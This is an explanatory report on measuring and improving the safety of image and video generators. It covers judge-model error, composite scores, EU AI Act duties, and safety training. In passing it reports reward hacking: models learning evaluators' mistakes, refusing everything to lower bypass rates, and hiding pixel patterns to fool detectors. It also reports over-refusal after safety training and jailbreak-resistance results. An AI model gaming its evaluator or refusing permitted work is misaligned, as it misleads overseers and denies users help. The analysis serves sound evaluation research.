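Model B led model C by one point under the social media platform's weights. Whether that lead reflects a real difference depends on how large the error in each score could be. The error comes partly from the choice of prompts and partly from the judge, and a table of averages doesn't show how large either part is.

### Sampling error

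Suppose two models each receive 200 prohibited requests, and one produces unsafe output for 10% of them and the other for 14%. Another 200 requests would have given slightly different rates. The standard error (SE) measures how much a result typically varies for this reason. For the difference between two independent rates, it is

SE = √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ]

With these rates and 200 prompts per model, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from −2.4 to 10.4 points. Because the interval includes zero, the test has not established which model is safer. The evaluators would need about 1,000 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

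They can measure the difference more precisely with 200 prompts by giving both models the same ones and comparing the results prompt by prompt. Suppose 16 prompts produce unsafe output from both models, 4 only from the first and 12 only from the second. The rates are still 10% and 14%, but the standard error of the difference falls to about 2.0 points, which puts the 4-point difference on the borderline of what chance could explain.

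Prompts can also be less informative than you would expect from their number. If someone makes 200 prompts by rewording 20 originals, and a model tends to fail on every version of the same original, the test gives little more information than the 20 originals would.

### Judge error

Testing more prompts does not correct a judge's bias. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are unsafe, and the judge flags 90% of the unsafe outputs and 5% of the safe ones. It flags 90 unsafe outputs and 45 safe ones, so the measured rate is 13.5% when the true rate is 10%. With the same judge, the measured rate would be 5% for a model that produced no unsafe outputs.

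Evaluators who know both error rates can correct for them. If *q* is the reported rate, *s* the share of unsafe outputs that the judge catches and *c* the share of safe outputs that it clears, the true rate is

*p* = (*q* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

In the example, that is (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085/0.85, or 10%.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's error rates. If the judge really clears 93% of safe outputs, the corrected figure should be 7.8%, and if it clears 97%, 12.1%. An evaluator who estimated the 95% from 100 safe outputs could not rule out either, because the estimate has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

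The judge's error rates can also differ between generators. Suppose the judge catches 90% of the first model's unsafe outputs but only 60% of the second's, perhaps because the harmful details are harder to see. If the second model's true rate of unsafe outputs is 14%, its measured rate is 12.7%, below the first model's 13.5%, so the less safe model looks safer. To prevent this, people need to label a random sample of each model's outputs, including some that the judge cleared. A single agreement figure, such as the 86% for VMDT's video judge, is not enough for the correction because it does not separate missed harm from false alarms.

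### How good are judge models?

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, tested 23 multimodal models as judges of images. Their benchmark, SQUARE-Bench, has nearly 10,000 pictures from 22 generators, more than 3,000 real images and about 18,000 questions. The questions cover 38 narrow topics under four headings:

- **Semantics** concerns what the picture shows, including the number of objects and how they relate.
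- **Quality** covers technical flaws, aesthetics and malformed structures.
- **Authenticity** includes telling real images from generated ones and checking textures, geometry and consistency with world knowledge.
- **Responsibility** covers harmful content, the boundary between safe and unsafe pictures, and fairness.

The judges saw the picture and the question but not the prompt used to generate the picture. The table shows the share of correct answers for five of the judges and for the best of five human experts.

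| Judge | Semantics | Quality | Authenticity | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 60% | 84% | 93% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 90% | 75% | 77% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87% | 48% | 81% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 58% | 70% | 87% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 72% | 60% | 51% | 93% |
| Best human expert | 81% | 66% | 73% | 90% |
| Random guessing | 27% | 35% | 48% | 40% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall accuracy, about eight points above the best expert, but it ranked 17th on quality. The quality results need some caution because even the best expert disagreed with the answer key on a third of those questions. The key may therefore partly reflect taste.

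LLaVA-NeXT ranked fourth on responsibility and 22nd on both semantics and authenticity. The fourth place overstates its performance. The model cannot take several images at once, so its score leaves out the fairness questions, on which most other judges did poorly. On the questions that every model answered, it would tie for about seventh place.

Many models struggled to tell real images from generated ones. Gemini 3 Pro was right 84% of the time, but 13 of the 20 open models scored below the random baseline of 52%. Many judges also did worse on politically sensitive content than on other harmful content. GPT-5.2 got only 42% of the politically sensitive questions right, although, judging by the published percentages, there were only 19 of them.

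Zhao and colleagues also recorded what each generated picture was supposed to show. When the picture differed from that intention, the judges' accuracy was about 10 points lower on average, and when they were wrong, they chose the intended answer about 89% of the time. That 89% is partly due to the format, because the only wrong answer to a yes/no question about such a picture is the intended one. The mismatched pictures may also be harder to judge. Still, a judge that tends to see what should be there would miss the failures a plausibility test is meant to catch, such as an apple that never falls.

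### How judge errors change a composite score

A judge that misses the same share of errors for every model will still rank the models correctly on that dimension, but the order can change when evaluators average the result with another dimension. Suppose a hypothetical video model E makes physics errors in 40% of its clips and produces harmful output for 10% of prohibited requests, while model F's rates are 15% and 30%. F has the lower average failure rate, at 22.5% compared with 25% for E. If the judge misses half of the physics errors but makes no other mistakes, the measured averages become 15% for E and 18.75% for F, and E wrongly ranks first.

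| Model | True physical score | Reported physical score | Security score | True average | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 60 | 80 | 90 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| F | 85 | 92.5 | 70 | 77.5 | 81.3 |

F is better on the true average, but E is better on the reported one because the judge's errors halve the 25-point gap in physics, and so halve the effective weight of physics. Judge error multiplies every gap on a dimension by *s* + *c* − 1. Evaluators who weight the dimensions equally may therefore end up with unequal effective weights, especially since judge models tend to be more lenient about physics than about harmful content.

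### What to state with a score

A score also needs a description of what the evaluators tested. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) reports safety scores for language models and gives exact model versions, such as GPT-5 of 7 August 2025, along with the benchmark's release number and date. Providers can change a system without changing its name, so the date of the test matters too.

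Safeguard settings can matter as much as the model. DALL·E 3 refused acceptable requests far more often in ChatGPT than through the developer interface. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, which tested language models, turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks by about 45 percentage points.

The number of attempts is easy to overlook. If a prohibited request succeeds 5% of the time, a benchmark that makes one picture per prompt would report 5%, but a user who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

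### An integrated safety report

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines several kinds of safety test. The figures here come from the first version, dated 15 January 2026, which covers seven models. A revision published the next day leaves out Doubao 1.8.

Five of the seven models produce text, and the other two, Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5, generate images, so no model took every test. For the text models, there were four kinds:

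- **Benchmark** tests use existing collections of harmful or biased prompts, with text alone or with pictures.
- **Adversarial** tests try to get past the safeguards. With text alone, the researchers applied 30 attack methods to each of 100 harmful requests.
- **Multilingual** tests have the model judge whether content in 18 languages is safe. They measure its skill as a moderator, not the safety of its own output.
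- **Compliance** tests turn the EU AI Act, a US risk management framework and Singapore's principles for AI in finance into test questions.

The table gives average scores, where higher is better. The multilingual column averages the four sets of results in the paper's detailed table.

| Model | Text benchmarks | Text attacks | Multilingual | Compliance | Picture-and-text benchmarks | Picture-and-text attacks |
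|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 54.3 | 77.5 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 97.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1 | 41.2 | 67.0 | 73.5 | 82.5 | 75.4 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1 | 31.4 | 51.8 | 64.6 | 72.0 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2 | 33.4 | 64.0 | 77.1 | 83.3 | 78.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6 | 46.4 | 61.8 | 46.0 | 68.0 | 68.3 |

GPT-5.2 came first in all of these tests, so it stays first however they are weighted, but the order of the other models depends on the weights. Grok 4.1 Fast came last on the text benchmarks but second under text attacks, while Doubao 1.8 fell from third to last. The rank correlation between those two sets of results is only 0.3.

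The result for text attacks also depends on how the researchers count. GPT-5.2 gave a safe response to 54% of the attacks on average, but it withstood all 30 attacks for only 6 of the 100 requests. The lower figure better represents an attacker who keeps trying different methods. Grok 4.1 Fast withstood all 30 for 4 requests and Gemini 3 Pro for 2, but these differences are too small to rank the models.

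Refusals did not reliably indicate safety here. The judge model classed 81% of GPT-5.2's responses as refusals but far fewer as safe, because some responses began with a refusal and then gave harmful information.

That judge, Qwen3Guard, is from the same model family as Qwen3-VL, one of the systems it scored. The researchers also used a Qwen model to remove easy prompts from three of the text benchmarks. This filtering could have put Qwen3-VL at a disadvantage, because the remaining prompts were ones a related model found difficult.

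The leaderboards contain at least one error. The summary lists Grok 4.1 Fast's multilingual score as 45.97, which is its compliance score. Its detailed multilingual results average 61.75, which would move it from below Doubao 1.8 to above it. The summary also lists benchmark scores of 60% and 48% for the image generators, while the chapter on image safety lists 52% and 40%. Nano Banana Pro leads in both.

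Ma and colleagues use the results to profile each model's strengths and weaknesses. They say that Nano Banana Pro tends to turn harmful requests into safer pictures, while Seedream 4.5 relies on refusals and produces harmful pictures when these fail. In a test with GenBreak, a method for evading filters, Seedream 4.5 produced harmful pictures for 12% of nudity prompts and 19% of violence prompts, compared with 25% of each for Nano Banana Pro. Seedream 4.5 did much worse on hate prompts, producing harmful pictures for 84% of them, compared with 33% for Nano Banana Pro.

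The summary scores do not show this. Nano Banana Pro has a worst-case safe rate of 54% and Seedream 4.5 has one of 20%, but these rates count only safe pictures, not refusals. If refusals under GenBreak count as safe, as they do in the image benchmark, the rates are 72% and 62%. Seedream 4.5 is still behind, but only because of one category.

### Four ways to report the results

Evaluators can report scores as a profile, a Pareto front, a set of gates, or a weighted total with the range it takes under different weights. A gate is a minimum score that a model must reach regardless of its other scores. The table shows all four methods for hypothetical models A to D, with a gate of 50 on each dimension. For the totals, each dimension gets at least 20% of the weight.

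| Model | Profile: physical / security / forgery | On the Pareto front? | Passes all gates? | Range of totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 / 80 / 30 | Yes | No | 52.0–76.0 |
| B | 65 / 66 / 64 | Yes | Yes | 64.6–65.4 |
| C | 55 / 90 / 52 | Yes | Yes | 60.2–75.4 |
| D | 20 / 66 / 30 | No | No | 31.2–49.6 |

The profile keeps the most information, and readers can apply their own priorities to it. In the scores reported by the Future of Life Institute, GPT-5 had a higher average than Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.93 to 0.90. Its lead came entirely from system and operational risks, where it scored 0.98 to Claude's 0.81. The two tied on legal risks, and Claude led on societal risks and content safety, so a buyer worried about harmful content would have chosen wrongly from the average. However, profiles become hard to compare when there are dozens of models.

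Reporting the Pareto front rules out only D. This method needs no weights, but the reader must still choose among A, B and C, and with more dimensions almost every model may be on the front. A small measurement error can also move a model on or off the front.

The range of totals shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. A leads if physical plausibility gets 60% of the weight, C leads if security does, and B leads if forgery does. B's range is narrow because its total hardly depends on the weights. That total could still be imprecise, because the ranges don't include sampling or judge error.

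Of the four methods, only gates can exclude A for its forgery score regardless of its other strengths. They also create a sharp cutoff. C passes the forgery gate by two points, which could easily be measurement error, so evaluators should decide in advance whether the score itself or the lower end of its confidence interval must pass.

Setting a strict pass/fail limit on rare failures requires a large test. If none of 200 prohibited requests produces harmful output, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true failure rate is still about 1.5%. With no failures in *n* requests, this limit is roughly 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests without a failure.

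For a public report, the best starting point is a profile of separate scores with confidence intervals, plus gates for failures that good scores elsewhere should not offset. If the report includes a total, the range should appear beside it.

### Legal duties as gates

The law sets some gates. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit or intimate content without consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers both putting such systems on the EU market and using them there, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

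The ban also affects general-purpose image generators. According to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), it covers services without sufficient protections against this kind of misuse, while legal nudity remains allowed. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority says in Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* that the rules concern a system's intended purpose and use, not the technology itself.

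The law does not set a maximum harmful generation rate for a safeguard to count as "sufficient". The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Until the guidelines are final, a test can show how well a safeguard works but not whether a regulator will consider it sufficient.

A gate also needs someone to enforce it. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* relays a Politico report that nine of the ten most popular sites in the EU for digitally undressing people were still accessible on the ban's first day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators.

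According to EBX News' *The European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force* (2024), the AI Act also requires providers to design their systems so that synthetic audio, video, text and images carry a machine-readable mark and people can detect that they are artificial. The EU revised the Act in 2026, so providers need to check the current start date and any transition period for their systems.

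A test of this duty has to specify when the mark must be readable. A screenshot removes a provenance record, so a provider could pass a check of the original files but fail a check of the copies that people see.

The two duties also show why some results should not offset each other. A perfect watermark identifies a fake nude of a real person as artificial, but the picture is still an intimate image made without that person's consent.

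## How do evaluation suites guide model improvement?

A developer whose model fails a gate has to change something and test again. The first results suggest what to change, and the new results show whether the change was worth keeping. But once a developer uses a score to improve a model, the score becomes weaker evidence that the model is good.

### The improvement loop

If a test shows that objects in a model's videos hover when they should fall, the developer first has to locate the failure. Watching some of the clips will show whether the video model or the judge model is wrong, and whether objects hover in every kind of scene or only in some. For a security failure, the developer also needs matched harmless requests, because of the capability confound.

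Next, the developer chooses an intervention and writes down the conditions for keeping it in advance, which makes it harder to excuse a worse result afterwards. For example, physical plausibility must rise by at least five points, the harmful generation rate must stay below 1%, and a fixed set of detectors must still catch 90% of the videos.

The developer then retests the old and new versions on every dimension, using the same prompts, judges and detectors for both. Some prompts should be ones nobody consulted while choosing the intervention.

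Finally, the developer keeps or rejects the change. If the physics improves but the detectors now catch only 70% of the videos, the change doesn't meet the conditions set for it. The developer could add a watermark and try again, but the watermark is another change, so they would have to retest every dimension.

### Where to intervene

Developers can change the training data, the reward used in training, the way the model generates each output, or the filters around it.

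| Intervention | What it changes | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples the model learns from | The effect lasts and adds no work at generation time | Other behaviour can change too |
| Reward | What counts as success in training | It can target qualities that are hard to show in examples | The model can learn the evaluator's mistakes |
| Generation | The steps that produce each output | It needs no retraining, and the developer can switch it off | Generation often takes longer, and the model's existing abilities limit the gain |
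| Filters | Which requests and outputs get through | The developer can update them quickly | Over-refusal, and users of open models can remove them |

Where side effects are likely depends on the intervention. New training data can affect any part of the model's behavior. A new filter cannot change how debris falls in a clip it lets through, but it can change the average score by changing which clips get through. Filters can still make a large difference to users, as DALL·E 3's very different refusal rates in ChatGPT and the developer interface suggest.

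### Steering away from impossible events

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Physical Plausibility in Video Generation by Reasoning the Implausibility*, changed only the generation step. Before the video model starts, a language model infers from the user's prompt what should happen physically, then writes a second prompt that keeps the same objects and setting but breaks the relevant physical law. If the user asks for water vapour meeting cool glass, droplets should form gradually, so the second prompt describes glass covered in droplets from the start.

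The video model then steers away from the second prompt. Developers already do something similar with negative prompts, which list what a picture should not contain. At each step, the model predicts the noise to remove under both prompts and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Hao and colleagues identify two weaknesses in negative prompting. The predictions barely differ in the early steps, when the video is almost pure noise, so the steering is weakest while the layout is forming. Both predictions also start from the same half-finished video, which the user's prompt has already shaped.

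Their method therefore runs the two prompts as separate videos and fixes the strength of the push:

**ε̂** = **ε**⁺ + *λ* (**ε**⁺ − **ε**⁻) / ‖**ε**⁺ − **ε**⁻‖

Here **ε**⁺ is the noise prediction for the user's prompt, **ε**⁻ is the prediction for the impossible version, and *λ* sets the strength. The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If the difference between the predictions has size 0.1 at an early step and 2 at a later one, an ordinary negative prompt would push 20 times harder at the later step, while this method pushes equally hard at both. The drawback is that the model has to denoise two videos to produce one.

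The researchers used PhyGenBench, which has 160 prompts covering 27 physical laws, to test the method on two open video models. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| PhyGenBench domain | CogVideoX-5B before | CogVideoX-5B after | Wan2.1-14B before | Wan2.1-14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Optics | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Heat | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Materials | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
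| Average | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The paper reports better performance in all four domains, but CogVideoX-5B's heat score did not change. Its average gain of 0.02 is equivalent to about three of the 160 prompts going from complete failure to full marks, which could easily be chance. Wan2.1-14B's gain is equivalent to 16 prompts and is much more convincing.

However, that gain did not carry over to a second benchmark, VideoPhy. Wan2.1-14B's physics score stayed at 0.35, although its score for following the prompt rose from 0.49 to 0.52. CogVideoX-5B's physics score rose only from 0.39 to 0.40. Hao and colleagues point out that VideoPhy's automatic evaluator is not given the prompt and may miss important details. This is a reasonable explanation, but the improvement could also be partly specific to PhyGenBench.

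The physics reasoning contributed less than the paper's title suggests. The full method raised Wan2.1-14B's PhyGenBench average from 0.40 to 0.50. Without the reasoning, the average still reached 0.47, while without the new way of steering it reached only 0.43. Chemical reactions remained difficult even when the language model described the impossible version correctly.

The main experiments retested physical plausibility and adherence to the prompt, but not physical safety, security or forgery risk. Security and forgery results could both have worsened, since prohibited scenes and fakes may also have become more convincing.

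### Improvement guided by measured trade-offs

The ICCV paper *Trade-offs in Image Generation* sorted pairs of dimensions by how a model's scores on them interact. Zhang and colleagues then tried two ways of using those results to improve models. In the first, they generated images, scored them and fine-tuned the model on those that were balanced across the target dimensions. In the second, they left the model unchanged and used its results to write instructions for GPT-4, which then rewrote each user's prompt.

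The paper calls both methods fine-tuning in places, but its text attributes the main results to rewritten prompts, including the image model Sana's gains on all ten dimensions. Realism rose from 0.57 to 0.60, and toxicity, where higher is better, rose from 0.35 to 0.37. The largest gain by far was on bias, from 0.48 to 0.66. A prompt rewriter could produce a gain like that just by asking for a more varied group of people.

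The researchers used TRIG-Bench results to write the instructions and then tested the outcome on TRIG-Bench with the same scoring method. The gains may therefore be smaller on unfamiliar prompts or with another judge.

The fine-tuning experiment avoids part of this problem because it uses a different benchmark, HEIM. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5, using the measures listed in the supplement by Zhang and colleagues. CLIPScore automatically measures how well a picture matches a text.

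| HEIM dimension | Before | After | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the prompt | 0.24 | 0.25 | CLIPScore |
| Reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 | CLIPScore |
| Knowledge | 0.25 | 0.33 | CLIPScore |
| Quality | 0.29 | 0.30 | Distance from real pictures |
| Aesthetics | 0.60 | 0.61 | Automatic aesthetic score |
| Originality | 0.61 | 0.65 | Automatic aesthetic score |
| Bias | 0.50 | 0.60 | Gender proportion |
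| Toxicity | 0.38 | 0.55 | Rate of unsafe pictures |

The paper calls all eight changes improvements, but if the toxicity figure is the rate of unsafe pictures, the model got much worse, going from 38% to 55%. The researchers may have reversed the scale without saying so. The bias result is also unclear, since a gender proportion of 0.50 would normally be ideal. A developer would need to know which direction is good before deciding whether to keep this change.

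Of the three dimensions, both experiments retested security only through toxicity, and physical plausibility only loosely, through realism or quality. Neither retested forgery risk.

### Safety training and its side effects

The most thorough comparison of interventions covers models that interpret images and answer in text. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents MultiTrust-X, a benchmark of 32 tasks. The researchers applied eight existing interventions to one open model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and then developed their own, RESA.

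The table shows some of the results on a scale from 0 to 100. The first truthfulness score covers the model's own errors, and the second covers errors after misleading input. A jailbreak is an attempt to get past a model's safeguards. The average also includes seven other scores.

| Version of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Average | Truthfulness: own errors | Truthfulness: misleading input | Resistance to jailbreaks |
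|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.5 | 54.1 | 48.4 | 37.4 |
| VLGuard (trained mainly on refusals) | 67.4 | 48.0 | 38.8 | 97.6 |
| SPA-VL (trained on preferred answers) | 66.0 | 48.1 | 40.3 | 91.8 |
| ETA (checks answers at generation time) | 55.5 | 51.1 | 39.0 | 74.1 |
| FARECLIP (replaces the image encoder) | 50.2 | 45.6 | 35.3 | 45.4 |
| RESA with general examples | 66.3 | 54.5 | 40.2 | 98.7 |
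| RESA-R, safety examples only | 69.7 | 41.7 | 32.6 | 99.0 |

VLGuard raised the average by 19 points but lowered both truthfulness scores. Six of the ten scores in the average concern safety, fairness or privacy, where the right response is often to refuse, so a model that refuses readily tends to get a higher average.

All eight existing methods lowered the score for misleading input by 8 to 13 points. Such similar losses are surprising because the methods work so differently, and some of the loss could come from a difference in how the researchers tested the original model.

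The researchers then varied one factor at a time. First, they compared 2,000 safety examples from VLGuard, mostly refusals, with 2,000 preferred answers from SPA-VL. Resistance to attacks that combine pictures and text was 99.6 with VLGuard and 57.5 with SPA-VL. But the VLGuard version was worse at identifying risks in a picture, scoring 67.3 compared with 76.8 for SPA-VL, because it often began with "I'm sorry" when asked only what was dangerous.

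Adding ordinary examples to the VLGuard data recovered some of the lost ability. On a test of harder reasoning about images, the original model scored 61.3, and the version trained only on safety data scored 50.8. Adding 8,000 ordinary examples raised the score to 59.1, and adding 15,000 brought no further improvement. Resistance to the combined attacks stayed above 99 throughout.

The training method mattered too. On the SPA-VL data, direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows a model both a better and a worse answer, gave a resistance score of 77.9, compared with 51.1 for training on the better answers alone. However, other developers had already trained the DPO model, so its training may have differed in other ways.

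Changes at generation time helped less but also did less harm. ETA raised resistance to the combined attacks from 22.4 to 67.5 and lowered the reasoning test score by about one point.

RESA adds a written chain of reasoning before each answer in the VLGuard data. Training on this data with 10,000 general examples in the same format nearly eliminated successful jailbreaks and kept the first truthfulness score at its original level. The resulting model still did worse than the original with misleading input, and its score on unfamiliar kinds of images fell from 74.1 to 65.4.

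These experiments retested security in depth but not physical plausibility or forgery risk, because the models do not generate pictures. The results therefore only suggest how safety training might affect an image generator. LLaVA-1.5 is also an old, small model, and a newer one might lose less from safety training.

### A weighted sum or a constraint?

RESA-R has the highest average in the table but the lowest truthfulness scores. A developer who wants the highest average without letting the first truthfulness score fall below the original 54.1 would choose RESA with general examples. Its average is 3.4 points lower than RESA-R's, but it avoids a 12-point loss in truthfulness.

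In this case, a large enough weight on truthfulness could also have avoided the loss. Sometimes no weights can select the version a developer wants. Suppose training produces three checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model:

| Checkpoint | Physical | Security | Total with equal weights | Security at least 60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 40 | 65 | No |
| Q | 60 | 62 | 61 | Yes |
| R | 40 | 90 | 65 | Yes |

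If physical plausibility has weight *w* and security has weight 1 − *w*, Q scores higher than P only when *w* is below about 0.42, and higher than R only when *w* is above about 0.58. No weight satisfies both conditions, even though Q is on the Pareto front.

On a graph of the two scores, a straight line joins P to R. At Q's security score of 62, the line is at 68 for physical plausibility, but Q scores only 60. A weighted sum of the two scores can never select a point below that line. However, a developer who requires a security score of at least 60 and then maximises physical plausibility will choose Q.

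During training, a developer can impose this requirement by subtracting points only for a shortfall. With a penalty of two points for every security point below 60, P's physical score of 90 falls to 50. Q keeps its 60 and R its 40, so Q scores highest. An ordinary weighted reward would keep rewarding extra security above 60 and could move the model towards R.

Under this constraint, the result depends on where the developer sets the limit. If the limit were 63, Q would fail by one point and R would be chosen, even though R scores 20 points lower on physical plausibility. Measurement error could also change the result, as it could with any pass/fail limit.

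### Turning an evaluator into a reward

An evaluator can improve a generator's output in several ways. The simplest is best-of-*N* sampling, in which the generator makes several videos and the evaluator picks one, leaving the generator unchanged. An evaluator can also compare two videos and pass the result to a method such as DPO, which trains the generator to favour the winner. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator's score serves directly as the reward.

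One popular form of reinforcement learning is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model produces several outputs for one prompt, and each output's reward counts relative to the group:

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

If four videos get scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.41 for the best video, −1.41 for the worst and 0 for the other two. Training then makes outputs like the best one more likely. Only the differences between scores matter, so training is unaffected if the evaluator scores every video too high by the same amount. But if it scores videos with a particular kind of error too high, the model learns to make that error.

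He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VideoScore2*, built an evaluator that could serve as a reward. It explains its judgement and then scores a video from 1 to 5 on visual quality, agreement with the prompt, and physical and common-sense consistency. The researchers trained it on human ratings of about 27,000 generated videos. They also used GRPO, giving the evaluator full reward when all three scores matched the human ratings and none when any score was off by two or more.

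To test VideoScore2, the researchers had six video models make five clips for each of 500 prompts and used it to choose the best. The chosen clips did better than randomly selected ones on five VBench measures. Using VBench instead of VideoScore2's own scores made the test fairer, but the test covered selection, not training. The researchers also left out very strong video models to make the effect easier to see.

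VideoScore2 is least reliable on physical consistency. It matched the human score exactly for 50% of videos on visual quality, 44% on agreement with the prompt and 39% on physical consistency. Its predecessor also matched 39% on physical consistency. A generator trained on the sum of the three scores would therefore get its least reliable feedback on physical consistency. None of the three scores measures security or detectability.

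*VQ-Insight* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) links evaluator and generator more closely. Its evaluator learns to score still images and then to judge videos. Finally, the researchers alternate between fine-tuning the evaluator and fine-tuning a particular video generator. This should help because a fixed evaluator becomes outdated as the generator's mistakes change.

One of VQ-Insight's own rewards shows how easily a formula can miss its purpose. To teach the evaluator to pay attention to the order of frames, Zhang and colleagues shuffle them and compare its chance of answering correctly with and without shuffling. The evaluator gets a bonus of 0.3 if

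*w*(ordered) > 0.8 × *w*(shuffled)

But an evaluator that ignores frame order also gets the bonus. If it is right 60% of the time whether or not the frames are in order, its score of 0.6 exceeds the threshold of 0.48. The factor would have to be above 1 to require clearly better performance on ordered frames, so either the printed value is a mistake or the reward does not do what the paper describes.

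### When the same evaluator trains and tests

If developers use the same evaluator to train and test a generator, training will not correct the errors that the evaluator misses, and the final score will not reflect them. For example, the evaluator may fail to detect that a collapsed flyover has reappeared intact.

The score will also overstate the improvement, even if the evaluator is unbiased. Suppose the true quality of a generator's clips follows a bell curve and the evaluator adds random errors with the same spread. The highest-scoring of five clips will have a score about 1.6 standard deviations of true quality above average, but its true quality will be only 0.8 above. With 100 clips, the figures are 3.5 and 1.8. Stronger selection still improves the clips in this example, but the gap between scored and true quality more than doubles. Scores from a second evaluator with independent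 errors would, on average, match the true improvement.

Real evaluators also make systematic errors, and a model trained with reinforcement learning can learn to exploit them. GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty limits how much a faulty reward can change the model, but it doesn't correct the reward.

### Better scores without better models

A model can raise its score on each dimension without achieving the goal behind it. A model that refuses every request lowers its bypass rate, and a video model can avoid errors in mechanics by making objects move less, much as the hovering apple received half marks without falling.

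Developers can also tune a model to prompts they already know, even without training on them, for instance by trying 20 settings and publishing the one that scores best. He et al. stopped training VideoScore2 after 300 steps because its scores on their test benchmarks peaked there. This prevented overtraining, but they used the same benchmarks to choose the final version and to test it, so the published scores may be slightly too high.

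Using a detector to improve a generator can increase forgery risk. A developer who wants realistic videos could reward the generator whenever the detector classifies its output as authentic. Generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, learn in much this way, using a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. If the detector looks for impossible motion, the generator has to correct its physics to pass, so realism and forgery risk rise together. The generator may learn only to hide invisible pixel patterns if the detector relies on those instead, which makes forgeries harder to catch without making the video look better.

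The obvious precaution is to keep the detectors used for testing out of training. This makes the test more reliable but does not remove the underlying conflict, because rewarding realism could have a similar effect without any detector. A developer who wants traceable output could instead require every video to carry a watermark that survives ordinary editing.

### Safety scores that follow capability

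A safety score can also improve simply because the model has become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined results on general ability tests into one capability score for each of dozens of language models, then compared it with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with both general capability and training compute. The researchers use "safetywashing" to mean presenting such capability gains as advances in safety.

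A benchmark whose scores rise with general capability can still measure something useful, because a model that makes fewer factual errors is better, whatever the reason. But its developer cannot credit a safety programme for a gain that a larger model would have brought anyway. Ren and colleagues therefore want safety research to target properties that researchers can separate from general capability.

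The opposite mistake, the capability confound, is to treat a model's lack of ability as a safeguard. Both mistakes can occur with the same image generator. As the generator improves, its physical plausibility score rises, which a developer might advertise as a safety improvement, but its harmful generation rate may rise too.

Later results show that the link varies. In the MultiTrust-X study, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between general ability and overall trustworthiness across models that interpret images. A straight-line relationship with that correlation would account for about half the variation (0.69² ≈ 0.48). Most of the narrower scores correlated only weakly with one another.

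Their experiments on LLaVA-1.5 are better evidence that security can improve separately from general ability. VLGuard raised resistance to jailbreaks by 60 points while the model became less truthful and worse at reasoning about images, so greater capability cannot explain the gain. To rule out safetywashing, a developer can run general ability tests before and after each change and check whether security improved by more than the change in ability would predict.

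### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

The best-tested safeguard is a second benchmark not used in tuning. Testing on VideoPhy showed that Wan2.1-14B's physics gain on PhyGenBench transferred weakly. He and colleagues also tested VideoScore2 on four benchmarks built by other teams. It had the highest average, but on VideoPhy2's test videos it scored 33.6, below the 37.6 scored by the evaluator made for that benchmark.

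Two methods reduced the side effects of safety training in the MultiTrust-X experiments by Zhang and colleagues, though neither fully prevented them. Mixing in ordinary examples restored much of the lost ability, and adding written reasoning raised the reasoning score from 50.8 to 55.0 with almost no loss of resistance to jailbreaks.

Other precautions remain recommendations. None of the experiments on Wan2.1-14B, Sana and LLaVA-1.5 set a hard limit on one dimension while improving another, tested whether a secret set of prompts keeps developers honest over many rounds of tuning, or retested physical plausibility, security and forgery risk together after a change. A useful first experiment would be to apply the method of Hao and colleagues to a video model, then measure how often it generates harmful content and run the same detectors on clips made before and after the change.
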